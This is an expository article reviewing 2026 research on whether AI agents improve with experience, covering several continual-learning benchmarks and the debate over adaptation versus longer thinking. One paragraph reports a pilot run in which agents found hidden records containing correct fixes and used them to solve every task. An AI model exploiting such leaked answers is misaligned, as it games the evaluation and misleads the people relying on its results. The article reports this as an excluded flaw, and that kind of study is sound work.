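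Sonnet gained most on the sequences in which an agent can reuse what it has stored almost directly. For example, a transmitter that appeared six scans ago still exists, and an agent that saves each year's sales has more data to forecast from. In poker, by contrast, the agent has to infer an opponent's policy from a few hands and then change its own play. Across all 12 systems, half of the results in poker and the clinical studies were worse with experience than without. Most of these declines were small enough to be due to chance, but with a notepad Sonnet's winnings fell from 317 big blinds, the game's unit of betting, to 115. The test therefore measures memory at least as much as the ability to work something out.

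Agents failed to learn in several ways. Some overreacted to feedback. In the sales sequence, after a forecast scored 0.945 out of 1, one agent lowered its estimate of demand for a bed frame in New York and predicted flat sales of about 230 a year. When the score slipped to 0.936, it predicted growth of about 16% a year, reaching 580. Both scores were close to perfect, so it had little reason to make either change. Other agents did not use what they had seen. In the fifteenth clinical study, 28 of the 36 groups of patients depended on variables that this study had not recorded but earlier ones had. The agent treated these groups as not applicable and gave them all the same survival rates. In the database sequence, agents often kept wrong early beliefs even after learning that their answers were wrong.

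To test whether lessons still help after the environment changes, the researchers also measured the gain on the first task after each change, when only old lessons can help, separately from the gain on the tasks that followed. ACE and GPT-5.4 with plain context gained almost nothing on those first tasks. They improved mainly through repeated exposure to one situation and lost the benefit when the situation changed.

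### Playing one board game ten times

The research group Epoch AI tests learning by having agents repeatedly play the same board game, *Earthborne Rangers*. The player builds a deck of 24 cards, explores a wilderness, and can complete up to 21 objectives in the part of the game that Epoch uses. One playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours. The game needs little spatial reasoning, and it is obscure, so models are unlikely to have memorised how to win it. Agents can read the rulebook and take notes, and they are told that only their last few playthroughs count.

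Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that the scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stayed roughly flat over 30 playthroughs. These models beat those from the year before only because they started from a higher level.

The agents' tactics explain much of this. Damage in the game removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert loses about 0.6 cards per round and gets about 15 rounds a day, whereas random play loses 3.5 and gets about five. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1 and got about eight. They also explored little, like the models that chose among buttons in Schmied and colleagues' experiments. There are 32 broad types of deck, but each model used its favourite in at least half of its practice games. A strategy guide by an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, so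 the agents had trouble carrying out good advice as well as discovering it. (Epoch later wrote a more detailed guide, which helped more.)

These first results had no reset run. Later in July, Epoch added a comparison that serves the same purpose. One group of runs gets eight practice playthroughs and then two that count. The other gets only the two that count and is told to score as high as possible straight away. The *learning score* is the difference between the two groups' best results. At first it was zero or negative for every model. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* page, by October Claude Opus 5.5 had gained 5 objectives from practice in one setting, and other frontier models had gained 2 to 3. Epoch has also seen more capable models take better notes. These findings contradict the July headline, at least for the newest models.

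Thirteen people completed Epoch's study, and the best of them reached all 21 objectives. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, frontier models have on average reached more objectives than the median participant and have occasionally matched the best. Part of Astra's improvement came from a single card that lets the player avoid most of the damage and travel. Earlier models had used the card but, unlike the best human player, had not discovered its full potential. Epoch accepted the strategy as legitimate but banned the card in September to test a broader range of skills. Several other leading models scored about the same with and without the ban.

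A high score on this test can reflect prior skill, so the learning score matters more here. But the learning score also depends on the software around the model. An agent's history is too long for its context, so software replaces the older parts with a summary, a step called *compaction*. Adjusting when compaction happened changed GPT-5.5's score by 13 percentage points, or nearly 3 objectives, which is as much as most frontier models have gained from practice.

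Epoch hired an outside auditor, Generality Labs, which praised the game test's design but thought the set-up held back learning. Agents filled their notes with anecdotes and left contradictions in them, so the auditor suggested making them reorganise the notes regularly. Epoch declined, arguing that keeping good notes is part of the ability it wants to measure. It did try 18 playthroughs instead of ten, but the extra practice made little difference.

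### Ordinary work without a reset

Asawa and colleagues argue that researchers can't test for learning by stringing together tasks from existing benchmarks, because a strong enough model could do them all without learning anything. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) strings such tasks together to test whether a long history helps or harms an agent that does ordinary work, which researchers couldn't find out from a sequence designed to reward learning.

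One study tested agents on GAIA2, in which an assistant handles email, contacts and a calendar on a simulated phone, and SWE-Bench Pro, in which an agent fixes problems in real software projects. Agents did up to 20 phone tasks or 40 software tasks in one session, keeping their conversation and files throughout, and also did each task in a fresh session for comparison. On average, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored within two percentage points of their fresh-session results when they kept their history, while DeepSeek v4 Pro scored 5.9 points lower.

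GPT-5.4's average on the software tasks barely changed, but the share of tasks it solved in all three attempts fell by 7.6 points. Across models and types of task, this measure of reliability fell in eight of nine cases.

Experience mainly changed how much work the agents did. They wrote 20% to 60% fewer tokens per task than in fresh sessions, and on the software tasks they read about a quarter to a third fewer files. On the phone tasks, they wrote small programs and reused them later, which saved effort but could also spread mistakes. One agent wrote a program that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130. It reused the program in later tasks without checking whether there were more contacts, which is almost the same mistake the invoice agent made. Agents succeeded on 77% of tasks with fixed-limit programs and 87% of tasks with programs that checked whether they had fetched everything.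 Froger and colleagues only observed this difference, so something other than the programs may explain part of it.

All three models did worse when software sessions could hold up to a million tokens of history instead of 200,000, and DeepSeek fell 15 points below its fresh-session score. Simply keeping the history in context did well in Continual Learning Bench, but Asawa and colleagues designed the benchmark's task sequences so that earlier tasks would help with later ones.

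The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train Muse Glimmer-30B, an open model, on phone tasks. In their main method, the model started from a saved history of about 100,000 tokens and did six tasks in a row. The reward for each task also depended on how well the model did on the later ones. The table shows the percentage of software tasks it solved after each kind of training. None of the training involved software tasks.

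| Training | Fresh sessions | One long session | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 25.6 | −20.2 |
| Single tasks | 46.3 | 24.4 | −21.9 |
| Single tasks after a long history | 47.6 | 41.3 | −6.3 |
| Six tasks in a row, no earlier history | 47.6 | 36.9 | −10.7 |
| Six tasks in a row after a long history | 48.0 | 42.0 | −6.0 |

Practice with a long history accounted for most of the improvement. Doing tasks in a row added little accuracy, but it cut the number of tokens the model wrote by 21% to 41%. Training taught the model to cope with its history, but the gain remained negative because the model still did better with no history.

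In a pilot run that the researchers excluded, agents in long sessions improved a great deal by learning from experience, though not in the way the researchers wanted. A misconfigured system let agents see hidden records containing the correct fixes. Agents in long sessions found these records during the early tasks and were solving every task by the third. Agents in fresh sessions never reached that point because each reset erased what they had discovered.

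### A faster start on research tasks

Experience can help only if tasks have something in common. In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier tests because most check whether a model can retrieve facts from long conversations or documents, and newer ones often use sequences of tasks without analysing what carries over from one to the next. Their test uses controlled sequences of tasks in coding, online research and language reasoning to check both whether experience helps and whether irrelevant experience interferes.

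Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, measured what an agent carries over from one machine-learning research task to the next. The agent worked through sequences of three to five related tasks, with 30 minutes per task to build a model, for example to forecast electricity use. It could run any number of experiments in that time, but saw no scores from the hidden test data. One copy of the agent kept its session and files from task to task, and another started afresh each time.

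All five agents found good solutions sooner when they kept their experience. A quarter of the way through the time limit, their best solution so far was ahead by 24 points on a 100-point scale. By the deadline, the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 submitted a clearly better final solution (by 7.6 points). The final scores of the other four, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, changed by less than one point. Each comparison rests on a single pair of runs, except for three repetitions with GPT-5.6 Sol.

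Almost all of the benefit came at the start. Agents with experience produced a working solution earlier, and usually a better one. When the researchers measured both time and quality from the first working solution, the gain from experience became negative for every agent. So experience did not make them better at improving a solution.

Qin and colleagues also tested whether the content of the lessons matters. On one sequence of tasks about energy systems, agents started every task in a fresh session. Some received cards summarising earlier experiments from the same sequence, some received cards from an unrelated sequence, and some received none. Relevant cards helped three of the four reported models find a better first solution, but slowed their search overall. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, relevant and irrelevant cards improved the final result by similar amounts. This suggests that some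 of the benefit of notes comes from general reminders rather than from what the agent learned about the problem. Comparing relevant cards only with no cards would have made the whole benefit look like learning.

### From simple household tasks to harder ones

*EmbodiedCLBench* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can combine skills from simple tasks to do harder ones. At each step in a simulated home, the agent sees a picture and chooses an action from a list, such as walking to a cup or opening a cabinet. A basic task, like putting the cup on the table, takes at least 6 steps, and an advanced task takes at least 12. The agent first did two related basic tasks, then attempted an advanced task with either the full record of its practice or a short summary it had written.

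The researchers ran two models, Qwen3.8-Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra, in four kinds of agent software. On average, agents finished 8% of the advanced tasks with no practice, 35% with the full record, and 30% with the summary. The gain varied widely. With the full record, GPT-5.6 Terra's completion rate rose from 11% to 52% in Codex but only from 11% to 16% in Hermes, an open-source agent.

One practice task accounted for most of the improvement, raising Qwen's success rate from 8–10% to 28–40%. Adding up to five more tasks brought no steady rise, though more practice would be expected to help more if the agents were collecting and combining skills. The agents also chose impossible actions much less often after practice. A simpler explanation is that they learned how the simulation works, which one example is enough to teach. Practice on unrelated basic tasks would test this, since it would teach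 the same rules without the relevant skills.

### Tests that lack a reset run

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has the widest range of realistic work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 series of five assignments each, covering 89 jobs. In one series, the agent reviews an old processor design, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts a fix, prepares a security report and writes a notice for customers. To pass an assignment and move on to the next, the agent must meet every item on a checklist, which averages 27 items.

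The test covered 17 combinations of model and agent software. The best, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, completed 42% of the assignments with one submission each, and 48% when it could submit again after feedback on what kind of mistake it had made. Across all 17 combinations, the second submission added a median of 5.3 percentage points.

This is not a gain from experience in the sense used above. Some second attempts would succeed even if the feedback were useless, and the exam has no group that got a second attempt without feedback. The researchers point out that measuring what the agent carries over would require a matching run that resets its knowledge before each series.

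The low rate at which agents finish a whole series is also weak evidence about learning, because an agent that neither learned nor forgot anything would be expected to have a similar rate. With two submissions, the median agent passed the first assignment in 62.5% of the series and all five in 8.3%. An agent with a 62.5% chance of passing each assignment, regardless of what came before, would finish 0.625⁵, or 9.5%, of the series. The later assignments also have longer checklists, which could lower the rate further.

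The choice of agent software made a larger difference than the second submission did. With two submissions, six models completed an average of 28% of the assignments in Hermes and 17% in OpenClaw, another open-source agent.

*ARC-AGI-3*, a 2026 test from the ARC Prize Foundation, measures how well agents pick up skills within a single environment. Researchers disagree about whether it tests learning that carries over to later tasks. *Continual Learning Exam* classes it among tests whose later levels require knowledge from earlier ones. Asawa and colleagues object that its environments are stable and don't require agents to discover a hidden structure and use it in later tasks.

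### More thinking and the gain

To find out whether longer thinking makes an agent learn more from experience, researchers would need to test it with short and long thinking, each with and without experience. Suppose an agent that thinks briefly scores 0.50 without experience and 0.60 with it, and that longer thinking raises its score without experience to 0.60. If it then scores 0.70 with experience, longer thinking has made it better at the tasks, but its gain from experience is still 0.10. If it scores 0.80, that gain has doubled, so longer thinking has also helped it learn.

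None of the gains reported above comes from a test that varied both reasoning and experience. Continual Learning Bench and *Continual Learning Exam* used each model's default reasoning setting, and Froger and colleagues used high reasoning for every model. Epoch AI varied the amount of practice. These tests can show that experience helped, but not whether more reasoning would have increased the benefit or replaced it.

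Two experiments come closer by letting agents do more within each task. Qin and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol on one sequence with time limits of 15, 30 and 60 minutes per task. With more time, experience improved the first solution by more but the final one by less, probably because the agent without experience could use the extra time to catch up. This suggests that effort within a task can partly replace experience from earlier tasks. But the agent spent the time running experiments as well as thinking, and the experiments produced new information.

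Huang and colleagues varied the number of actions that an agent could waste before it failed. When agents could waste none, they finished 0% of the advanced tasks without practice and 15% with the full record of their practice. Allowing up to six extra actions helped both groups but did not close the gap. Extra actions are not the same as extra thought, so this result does not show whether more deliberation could replace experience.

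Agents with a long history may also think less, which makes their scores harder to interpret. In Froger and colleagues' tests, all the models had the same high reasoning setting in both kinds of session, but they wrote far fewer tokens in the long ones. A lower score with experience could therefore come from the history itself or from the reduced effort. The results for DeepSeek v4 Pro give a little evidence about which it was. After its history was summarised during the software tasks, its output over the next two tasks rose from 29% to 46% of what it wrote in fresh sessions, but its success rate did not recover. The summary had also removed details the agent might have needed, so the extra effort may have gone into finding them again.

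## The argument that learning from feedback matters more than longer thinking

None of these tests shows whether an agent gains more from experience or from longer thinking, so the claim that adaptation matters more rests on an argument. It has four premises:

1. Real work depends on facts, preferences and changes that are in neither a model's training data nor its first instructions.
2. Many of these show only when the agent acts and sees the result.
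3. Thinking longer can't replace that.
4. Current models are much weaker at using such feedback than at deliberating.

The conclusion is that agents benefit more from better adaptation than from longer thinking. No one writer makes the argument in quite this way, but each premise has prominent defenders.

### Where the argument comes from

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel popularized the fourth premise in June 2025. *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025) calls the lack of continual learning, meaning improvement through experience on the job, a huge bottleneck. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.) Patel had probably spent more than a hundred hours building tools on top of language models to tidy podcast transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays, and rated the results five out of ten.

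Patel was more bothered that the rating never rose. A human editor notices small things, works out why something failed and gets better month by month, whereas a model's user can only keep rewording the instructions. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving written notes to the next student, who has never played either. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with him.

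Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, had already argued that AI was about to move from learning mainly from what people have written to learning mainly from what agents do. They think most of the human data that could improve a strong agent has been used up or soon will be. Their example of this shift is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs by mathematicians and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. They also want agents to learn from long "streams" of experience. A health assistant, for example, could follow someone's sleep and exercise for months and change advice that isn't working.

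Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed go further and argue that no amount of preparation would be enough. They have long made this argument, but they also have a commercial interest in it, because they founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually.

### Training for everything in advance

Javed and Sutton's big world hypothesis, in the 2024 version quoted by *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is that in many decision problems "the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment". Sutton calls this obvious in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast interview, because the world contains many other agents. An agent therefore has to rely on a rough approximation tuned to the part of the world it is in, and retune it when it moves elsewhere.

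*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) states the idea mathematically, treating an agent as a program running inside a universal computer that represents the world. The paper proves that such an agent, however large, is equivalent to one that faces an environment with infinitely many possible states and sees only part of the current one.

That settles the point in principle, but it doesn't show how often a particular agent meets something it wasn't prepared for. An agent that adds up invoices needs to know one company's books, which might contain little it wasn't prepared for.

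The opposing idea is the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* explains that, if this is right, an agent trained in a rich enough set of simulations should cope with the real world straight away. But a general model of reality doesn't include what a particular employer wants, and thinking can't supply a fact if nothing in the weights or the context bears on it. Sutton makes the same point when he tells the investors interviewing him that what matters to him at that moment is what is going on in their minds, and that nobody can generate synthetic data about that.

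The interviewers also pointed out that some newer self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation, and that it seems to work. Javed asked how many engineers it took to build the simulator. They would have trained the car, found that it behaved unacceptably on real roads, corrected the simulator and tried again. On this account, the engineers learned from real feedback between versions, but the car itself stopped learning when they released it. So the success of simulation doesn't refute the first premise, though it suggests that a company with enough engineers can sometimes do the adapting for the model.

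The AI companies have a more practical answer, which Patel describes in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 26, 2026). A model trained on millions of tasks with checkable results should become good at making progress despite errors and ambiguity. Training may be only about a millionth as efficient per example as human learning, but the company pays for it once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. After that, the model's speed of learning within a session is what counts, and it has been improving. If people need six months to become useful in a job, a model's context could perhaps one day hold six months of experience.

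Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more optimistic than Patel and Sutskever. Transformer contrasts their pessimism with his public remark in August 2025 that Anthropic had "some evidence" on continual learning.

The first premise still holds under this answer, because the facts of the job are still missing on the first day and broad training only makes the model better at picking them up. The answer contradicts the fourth premise, that models are bad at picking up these facts, and the further claim that they need to change their weights to do it.

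It is also unclear how far broad training carries over. In an interview with Patel, Amodei said that models may get worse at long contexts because their developers trained them on shorter ones. Patel asks how training on office tasks could prepare a model to build a business from scratch if training on short tasks doesn't even prepare it for long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into the remark. Froger and colleagues' experiment fits Amodei's explanation, since practice with a long history removed most of their model's decline in long sessions. It also suggests that developers can fix this particular failure through training.

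### Asking instead of trying

An agent can sometimes find something out without acting, by searching, reading the manual or asking. The invoice agent that stopped after 20 invoices could probably have found the page limit in the accounting software's documentation, and three questions were enough to find out which of eight report formats an employer wanted. In cases like these the second premise is false. The useful skill is knowing what to look up, and deliberation helps with that.

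It helps only if the agent suspects there is something to look up. The invoice agent didn't check the documentation because it had no reason to think the list was incomplete until it received the message that there were 63 invoices.

Asking also fails when the other person can't answer. When Patel writes an essay with a model, for example, he gives it an outline and asks for one paragraph at a time, then rewrites each paragraph and shows the model his version. The model's suggestions are bad for about four paragraphs and then start to be good. He could presumably have described his taste at the outset, but like most people, he is much better at recognising what he likes than at stating it, so his rewrites give the model information that a list of instructions would have left out.

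In other cases nobody knows the answer. Javed's example is a drone that finds its way by echolocation, like a bat. No expert has the data to teach it, so it would have to learn from its own flights. Javed also says that if he moved his mouth and vocal cords exactly as Sutton does to say "Paris", a different sound would come out, so no one else can tell him which movements to make.

Silver and Sutton apply this to the way companies train models now. For example, an expert judges a model's cake recipe by reading it, without eating the cake. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement and argue that it caps what a model can learn, because the model can't discover a better recipe that the expert underrates. If someone eats the cake and reports how it tastes, that feedback is what they call a grounded reward.

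So the second premise holds in fewer cases than the argument suggests. It holds only when people can't state their preferences, nobody can predict the results, or something changes without being announced. The share of an agent's work that involves such cases depends on the job, and would be small in bookkeeping and large in running an election campaign.

Trial and error can also do harm that asking would avoid. An agent can't send every payment to learn which ones are fraudulent, and a company wouldn't want it to annoy customers to find out their limits.

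### Working out what a result means

Silver and Sutton support the third premise with history. A machine trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits in objects, one from 1,000 years ago in terms of God, and one from 300 years ago in terms of Newtonian mechanics. People moved from each way of thinking to the next by forming hypotheses, running experiments and observing the results. Without that contact with the world, Silver and Sutton argue, even a sophisticated agent would become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

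The example shows that thinking was not enough, but it doesn't show that thinking mattered less than experiment. Newton saw the same falling objects as everyone before him. Someone also has to decide what an experiment should test and what the result means.

Elicit's *Against RL* (January 2025) builds on this point. It argues that reinforcement learning may improve language models now but can't produce safe intelligence in the long run, and proposes "System 2 learning" instead. In this kind of learning, a model should reason explicitly about how its knowledge ought to change, whereas reinforcement learning makes whatever preceded a success more likely. This differs from what psychologists mean by System 2. Elicit also requires that using more computing power for learning should give better answers, and that the method could find surprising ones, like Move 37 in the program AlphaGo's 2016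 match against Lee Sedol, which no expert had expected.

This is hard to do if everything a model knows is in its weights, because nobody, including the model, can read them. So Elicit suggests looking at what the whole system around the model learns. In *Radically Better Reasoning*, a later interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Elicit's founders describe building explicit models of how parts of the world work, which people and other AIs can inspect and correct. They present this as a form of continual learning. ACE's list of lessons works on a similar principle, though Elicit wants something that supports reasoning about causes.

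The objection is stronger when feedback is scarce. Suppose an online shop changes a product's price, photograph and description in the same week, and sales fall. A developer who could rerun that week a thousand times could vary each change separately and see which one reduced sales. The shop gets only one result, so whoever runs it has to reason about the cause, perhaps by noticing that as many people as before opened the page but fewer bought, which points to the price. Patel himself stresses that feedback in business, politics and lawsuits is rare and can't be replayed. If so, careful thought about each result is worth most in those fields.

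Computing can also help a model learn more from the same experience. EfficientZero, a game-playing program, learned from two hours of an Atari game and would probably beat a person who had also just spent two hours on it. For each step in the real game, it simulated dozens of games using what it had learned so far. Patel thinks language models might learn real work in a similar way, by building simulations of a job and practising in them, which he calls "dreaming". He considers this idea much more speculative than the rest of his essay, since a company is far harder to simulate than an Atari game. If it works, it would make thinking longer and learning from feedback harder to tell apart.

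Thinking still can't replace feedback. The shop needs its sales figures, and EfficientZero needs its two hours of game experience. The third premise holds, but it doesn't show that feedback matters more than thinking, because an agent that misinterprets a result learns little from it. Silver and Sutton don't rank the two either. They want agents to learn a model of what their actions cause and then plan with it, and Sutton says that nobody in the field has yet achieved that combination.

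Sejin Kim and Sundong Kim (2024), in *System-2 Reasoning via Generality and Adaptation*, go further and count adaptation as a component of System 2. Under their definition, the question becomes which part of System 2 is lagging. That fits the research on human learning in which the rule-based system learns quickly. But the definition doesn't help a developer choose between working on longer chains of thought and working on better use of error messages.

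### How large the weakness is, and how fast it is shrinking

In 2025, Patel's evidence for the fourth premise was mostly one person's experience with the models of the time. Later tests support him in part, since agents have often gained little from experience and some have done worse with it. But models that deliberate have solved famous problems in mathematics.

Patel's 2026 essay adds a reason why one ability should have improved faster than the other. He argues that a task must have a checkable result and also be "grindable", meaning that a thousand copies of an agent can attempt it at once in identical conditions. Code is grindable because each copy can have its own version of the software. Shopping on a website is checkable, since the right item either arrives or doesn't, but Amazon would soon notice a thousand bots trying the same checkout and block them. Patel thinks this is one reason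 why agents have been slower to learn to use ordinary computer programs than to write code. He expects companies to solve this by building copies of the websites, but they can't build a copy of an event like the 1948 Texas Senate race.

If he is right, the training that produced long chains of thought can't simply be applied to real-world feedback, and the gap will not close by itself.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to Patel's 2025 essay, thought that people and AI differ in degree in how well they learn on the job. He argued that people learn from a colleague or from the outcome that something went well or badly, and then update, and that an AI could do the same with reinforcement learning. The AI would do this less well, because models are poor at judging their own work reliably and learn less from each example, but he thought both abilities were improving. Greenblatt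 also doubted that Patel's podcasting tasks were typical. He wrote that something other than learning on the job held models back on most useful tasks. Agents at the time couldn't match a programmer given three hours, usually because they got confused.

That limit has since risen to about twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's measure, and newer models are stronger still. Models improved greatly at real work without any breakthrough in learning on the job, as Greenblatt's view would predict. But once they no longer fail through confusion, not knowing the employer's habits may become their main limitation.

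Models have also been getting better at learning from practice. Epoch AI found no benefit from practice at its board game in July 2026 and a clear benefit for the best model by October. Two results on one game are too few to extrapolate from, and part of the change may come from software that manages the agent's history, but the claim that models don't learn from practice is out of date.

Forecasts of when AI will learn as people do differ by years. In a June 2025 essay, Patel put even odds on an AI that learns a white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032. One of the writers of *AI 2027*, a scenario of AI's near future, replied with even odds by the end of 2028, because AI would by then be speeding up AI research and an advance that might seem due in 2032 would come sooner. In December, Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, found it confusing that some people expected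 AGI soon and were also enthusiastic about training on checkable tasks, since a model that could learn like a person would not need its skills built in beforehand. He expected companies to release something called continual learning within a year, and human-level ability to take another five to ten years.

Even if the fourth premise is true, it does not establish the conclusion alone, because a large weakness is not always worth fixing first. The value of a fix also depends on how often an agent repeats similar work. Suppose an agent succeeds at 60% of its tasks. Longer thinking would raise this to 70% from the first task. Better learning would leave the first task at 60% and add two points with each further task, up to 90%. Over five tasks, thinking gives an expected 0.5 extra successes and learning 0.2. They are equal at eleven tasks, and over a hundred, thinking gives 10 extra successes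 and learning 27.6. These figures are invented, but most realistic ones would also favor thinking over a few tasks and learning over many. Better learning would greatly help an agent that does the same firm's accounts every month, but not one that a customer uses once on a problem with everything it needs in the prompt.

### Whether the weights have to change

People often confuse the claim that adapting to feedback matters more than longer thinking with the claim that adaptation must change a model's weights. Someone could accept the first claim and still think that notes and a long context are enough. The phrase "continual learning" adds to the confusion because it has been used in different senses. Patel used it in a 2025 essay to mean getting better at a job by any means, and in a 2026 essay to mean updating the weights from use.

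A footnote in Silver and Sutton's paper allows adaptation "by any means", including feedback in the context. Sutton is much stricter in the 2026 interview. When an interviewer pointed out that chatbots remember things about their users, he replied, "Their weights never change." Javed accepts that a model can store some things in its context but insists that it must also be able to change its weights. His example is people who lose proprioception, the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they relearn how by watching their feet, which means replacing knowledge that had been true all their lives.

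Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, disagreed with Patel in a 2025 reply. Lambert sees what Patel wants as "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". If somebody built software that gave a model every past post with its topic and number of readers, the model could probably make useful suggestions without new training.

The saxophone example applies better to some kinds of learning than others. A beginner who reads notes about breathing still has to train their lips through practice, but an agent that reads "keep requesting pages until one is incomplete" can simply do it. Notes of that kind clearly helped agents in AppWorld's simulated apps. Editing a podcast is somewhere in between, because an editor could write down some of what they know but would struggle to write down their feel for timing.

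Patel's 2026 case for learning in the weights rests partly on storage. While a model reads, it keeps a set of numbers for every token in its context, called the KV cache. For Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024, this takes 320 kilobytes per token. Its weights take up 140 gigabytes and hold what it learned from 15 trillion tokens, or 0.075 bits per token, so the cache uses about 35 million times as much storage per token. An hour of video comes to around a million tokens, so a model that watched everything an employee sees in six months of full-time work, about 1,040 hours, would need about 330 terabytes of cache, more than 2,000 times the size of its weights. Six months of reading and writing text at 50,000 tokens a day would need about 2 terabytes. Newer designs cut these figures, and notes or summaries cut them much more but lose detail. Patel has seen Claude Code undo an improvement it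 had helped to make because the summary of the session left out the reason for the change.

He also thinks that compression helps learning. People remember a few lessons from work rather than every day, and the rare people who recall everything can have trouble with abstractions. But a good set of notes also compresses experience.

His last argument is that AI companies waste much of their computing power. He estimates that 30% to 50% of it goes to serving users, and none of that improves the model, although the model's real mistakes show up only in use. This argument is about how to build future models, and has little bearing on whether an agent that already has its employer's corrections in its context can act on them today.

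The companies that do update a model's weights based on how people use it combine data from many users. Cursor, which makes software for programmers, trains its autocomplete model on which suggestions people accept, and the model handles more than 400 million requests a day. Javed objects that he would like to teach his own copy something specific without competing with 100,000 other people. A person could learn from the feedback that one user provides, but current training methods need more.

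Patel's preferred remedy is on-policy self-distillation. After a long session, the same model serves as a teacher with the whole session in its context and a student without it. The student attempts a task, and training moves its probability for each token towards the teacher's. For example, if the invoice agent's student gives a 10% probability to requesting another page, and the teacher, with the correction in its context, gives 90%, training raises the student's probability. The method needs no checkable reward, and it gives a signal at every token, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning gives one score for a whole attempt. A known difficulty is that after the student makes a mistake, the rest of its attempt follows a path the teacher would never have taken, so the teacher's probabilities stop being useful. Patel thinks the teacher could fix this by rewriting the attempt from the mistake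 onwards.

A more serious problem came up in a debate that Patel hosted with three researchers in September 2026, which 张 reports in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*. One of the researchers, Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, said that models start to lose general abilities after hundreds of small updates, with both on-policy distillation and ordinary training on examples. Reinforcement learning changes the weights less, but for the same reason adds little new knowledge. Beren Millidge, of the AI company Zyphra, described a general tension between staying able to learn and staying stable, which is why companies end up training new base models.

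Sutton calls this forgetting "totally curable". He proposes giving every weight its own learning speed, which the network also learns, so that one new example changes a few weights and leaves most alone. He would also keep adding fresh units with random weights, because a network loses its initial variety as it trains. Sutton and colleagues have published this second part as an algorithm called continual backprop. Even Javed, one of the strongest advocates of learning in the weights, doubts that anyone could apply the full method to an existing language model, and expects to have to train a new one from the start.

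*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* is more hopeful, arguing that models may be closer to learning by updating their weights than most researchers assume. It compares today's models to people with amnesia, who remember the past well but form no new memories. The founders of Engram, which sells this kind of training, say in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* that a team's knowledge should be trained into a model's weights. In the company's tests, though, the trained model got its new facts by reading notes and files.

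### Patel's change of mind

Patel, the best-known advocate of the argument, changed his forecast on November 13, 2026. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

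He bases part of his argument on measurements from inside the companies. METR found that Anthropic's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year before, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, compared with under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the researchers who used coding agents most went from spending about $1,000 a day on them to more than $7,000 over one summer, although spending doesn't measure what they got from the agents.

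The larger reason is mathematics. In 2024 models could barely solve problems from a high-school competition. By the autumn of 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel grants that models have been better at proving and refuting things than at asking new questions. He thinks this matters less in AI research, where a company mainly wants to know whether a change makes a model better and can run an experiment to find out. Grinding through conjectures gives mathematicians little of the understanding they want, but it could be very valuable to someone looking for a better training recipe.

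Patel (2026) keeps the fourth premise eleven days later in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, where he still says that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive. Of GPT-6 he says, "It can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can’t be my video editor." In 2025 he thought a real learner wouldn't need training on checkable tasks. Now he expects that training to produce AI researchers that will find better ways for models to learn. Someone who accepts this could agree that adaptation is the more valuable ability and still put the next year's effort into deliberation, as the quickest way to achieve adaptation.

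The plan depends on whether better learning can be checked. Cindy Wu objected to Patel that before you can improve a measure, you have to define it in a way that models can't cheat, and that this is most of the work. Patel's examples of such measures included how accurately a model predicts unseen text and how fast it masters a video game it has never played. The second is a test of adaptation. In Epoch AI's experience with a single board game, one card and the timing of summaries each changed scores a good deal, which suggests that Wu is right about how hard such measures are to define.

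Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, accepts the acceleration. He predicts that models will be superhuman engineers within a few years, which will make experiments much easier to run but won't make the models "dramatically different in nature". O'Neill raised a similar doubt in the September debate. Researchers at DeepMind were trying to reach intelligence through games when Alec Radford, at OpenAI, chose to train a network to predict the next word in a large amount of text. Nobody reached that idea by optimising for intelligence through games, and it is uncertain whether an AI system could.

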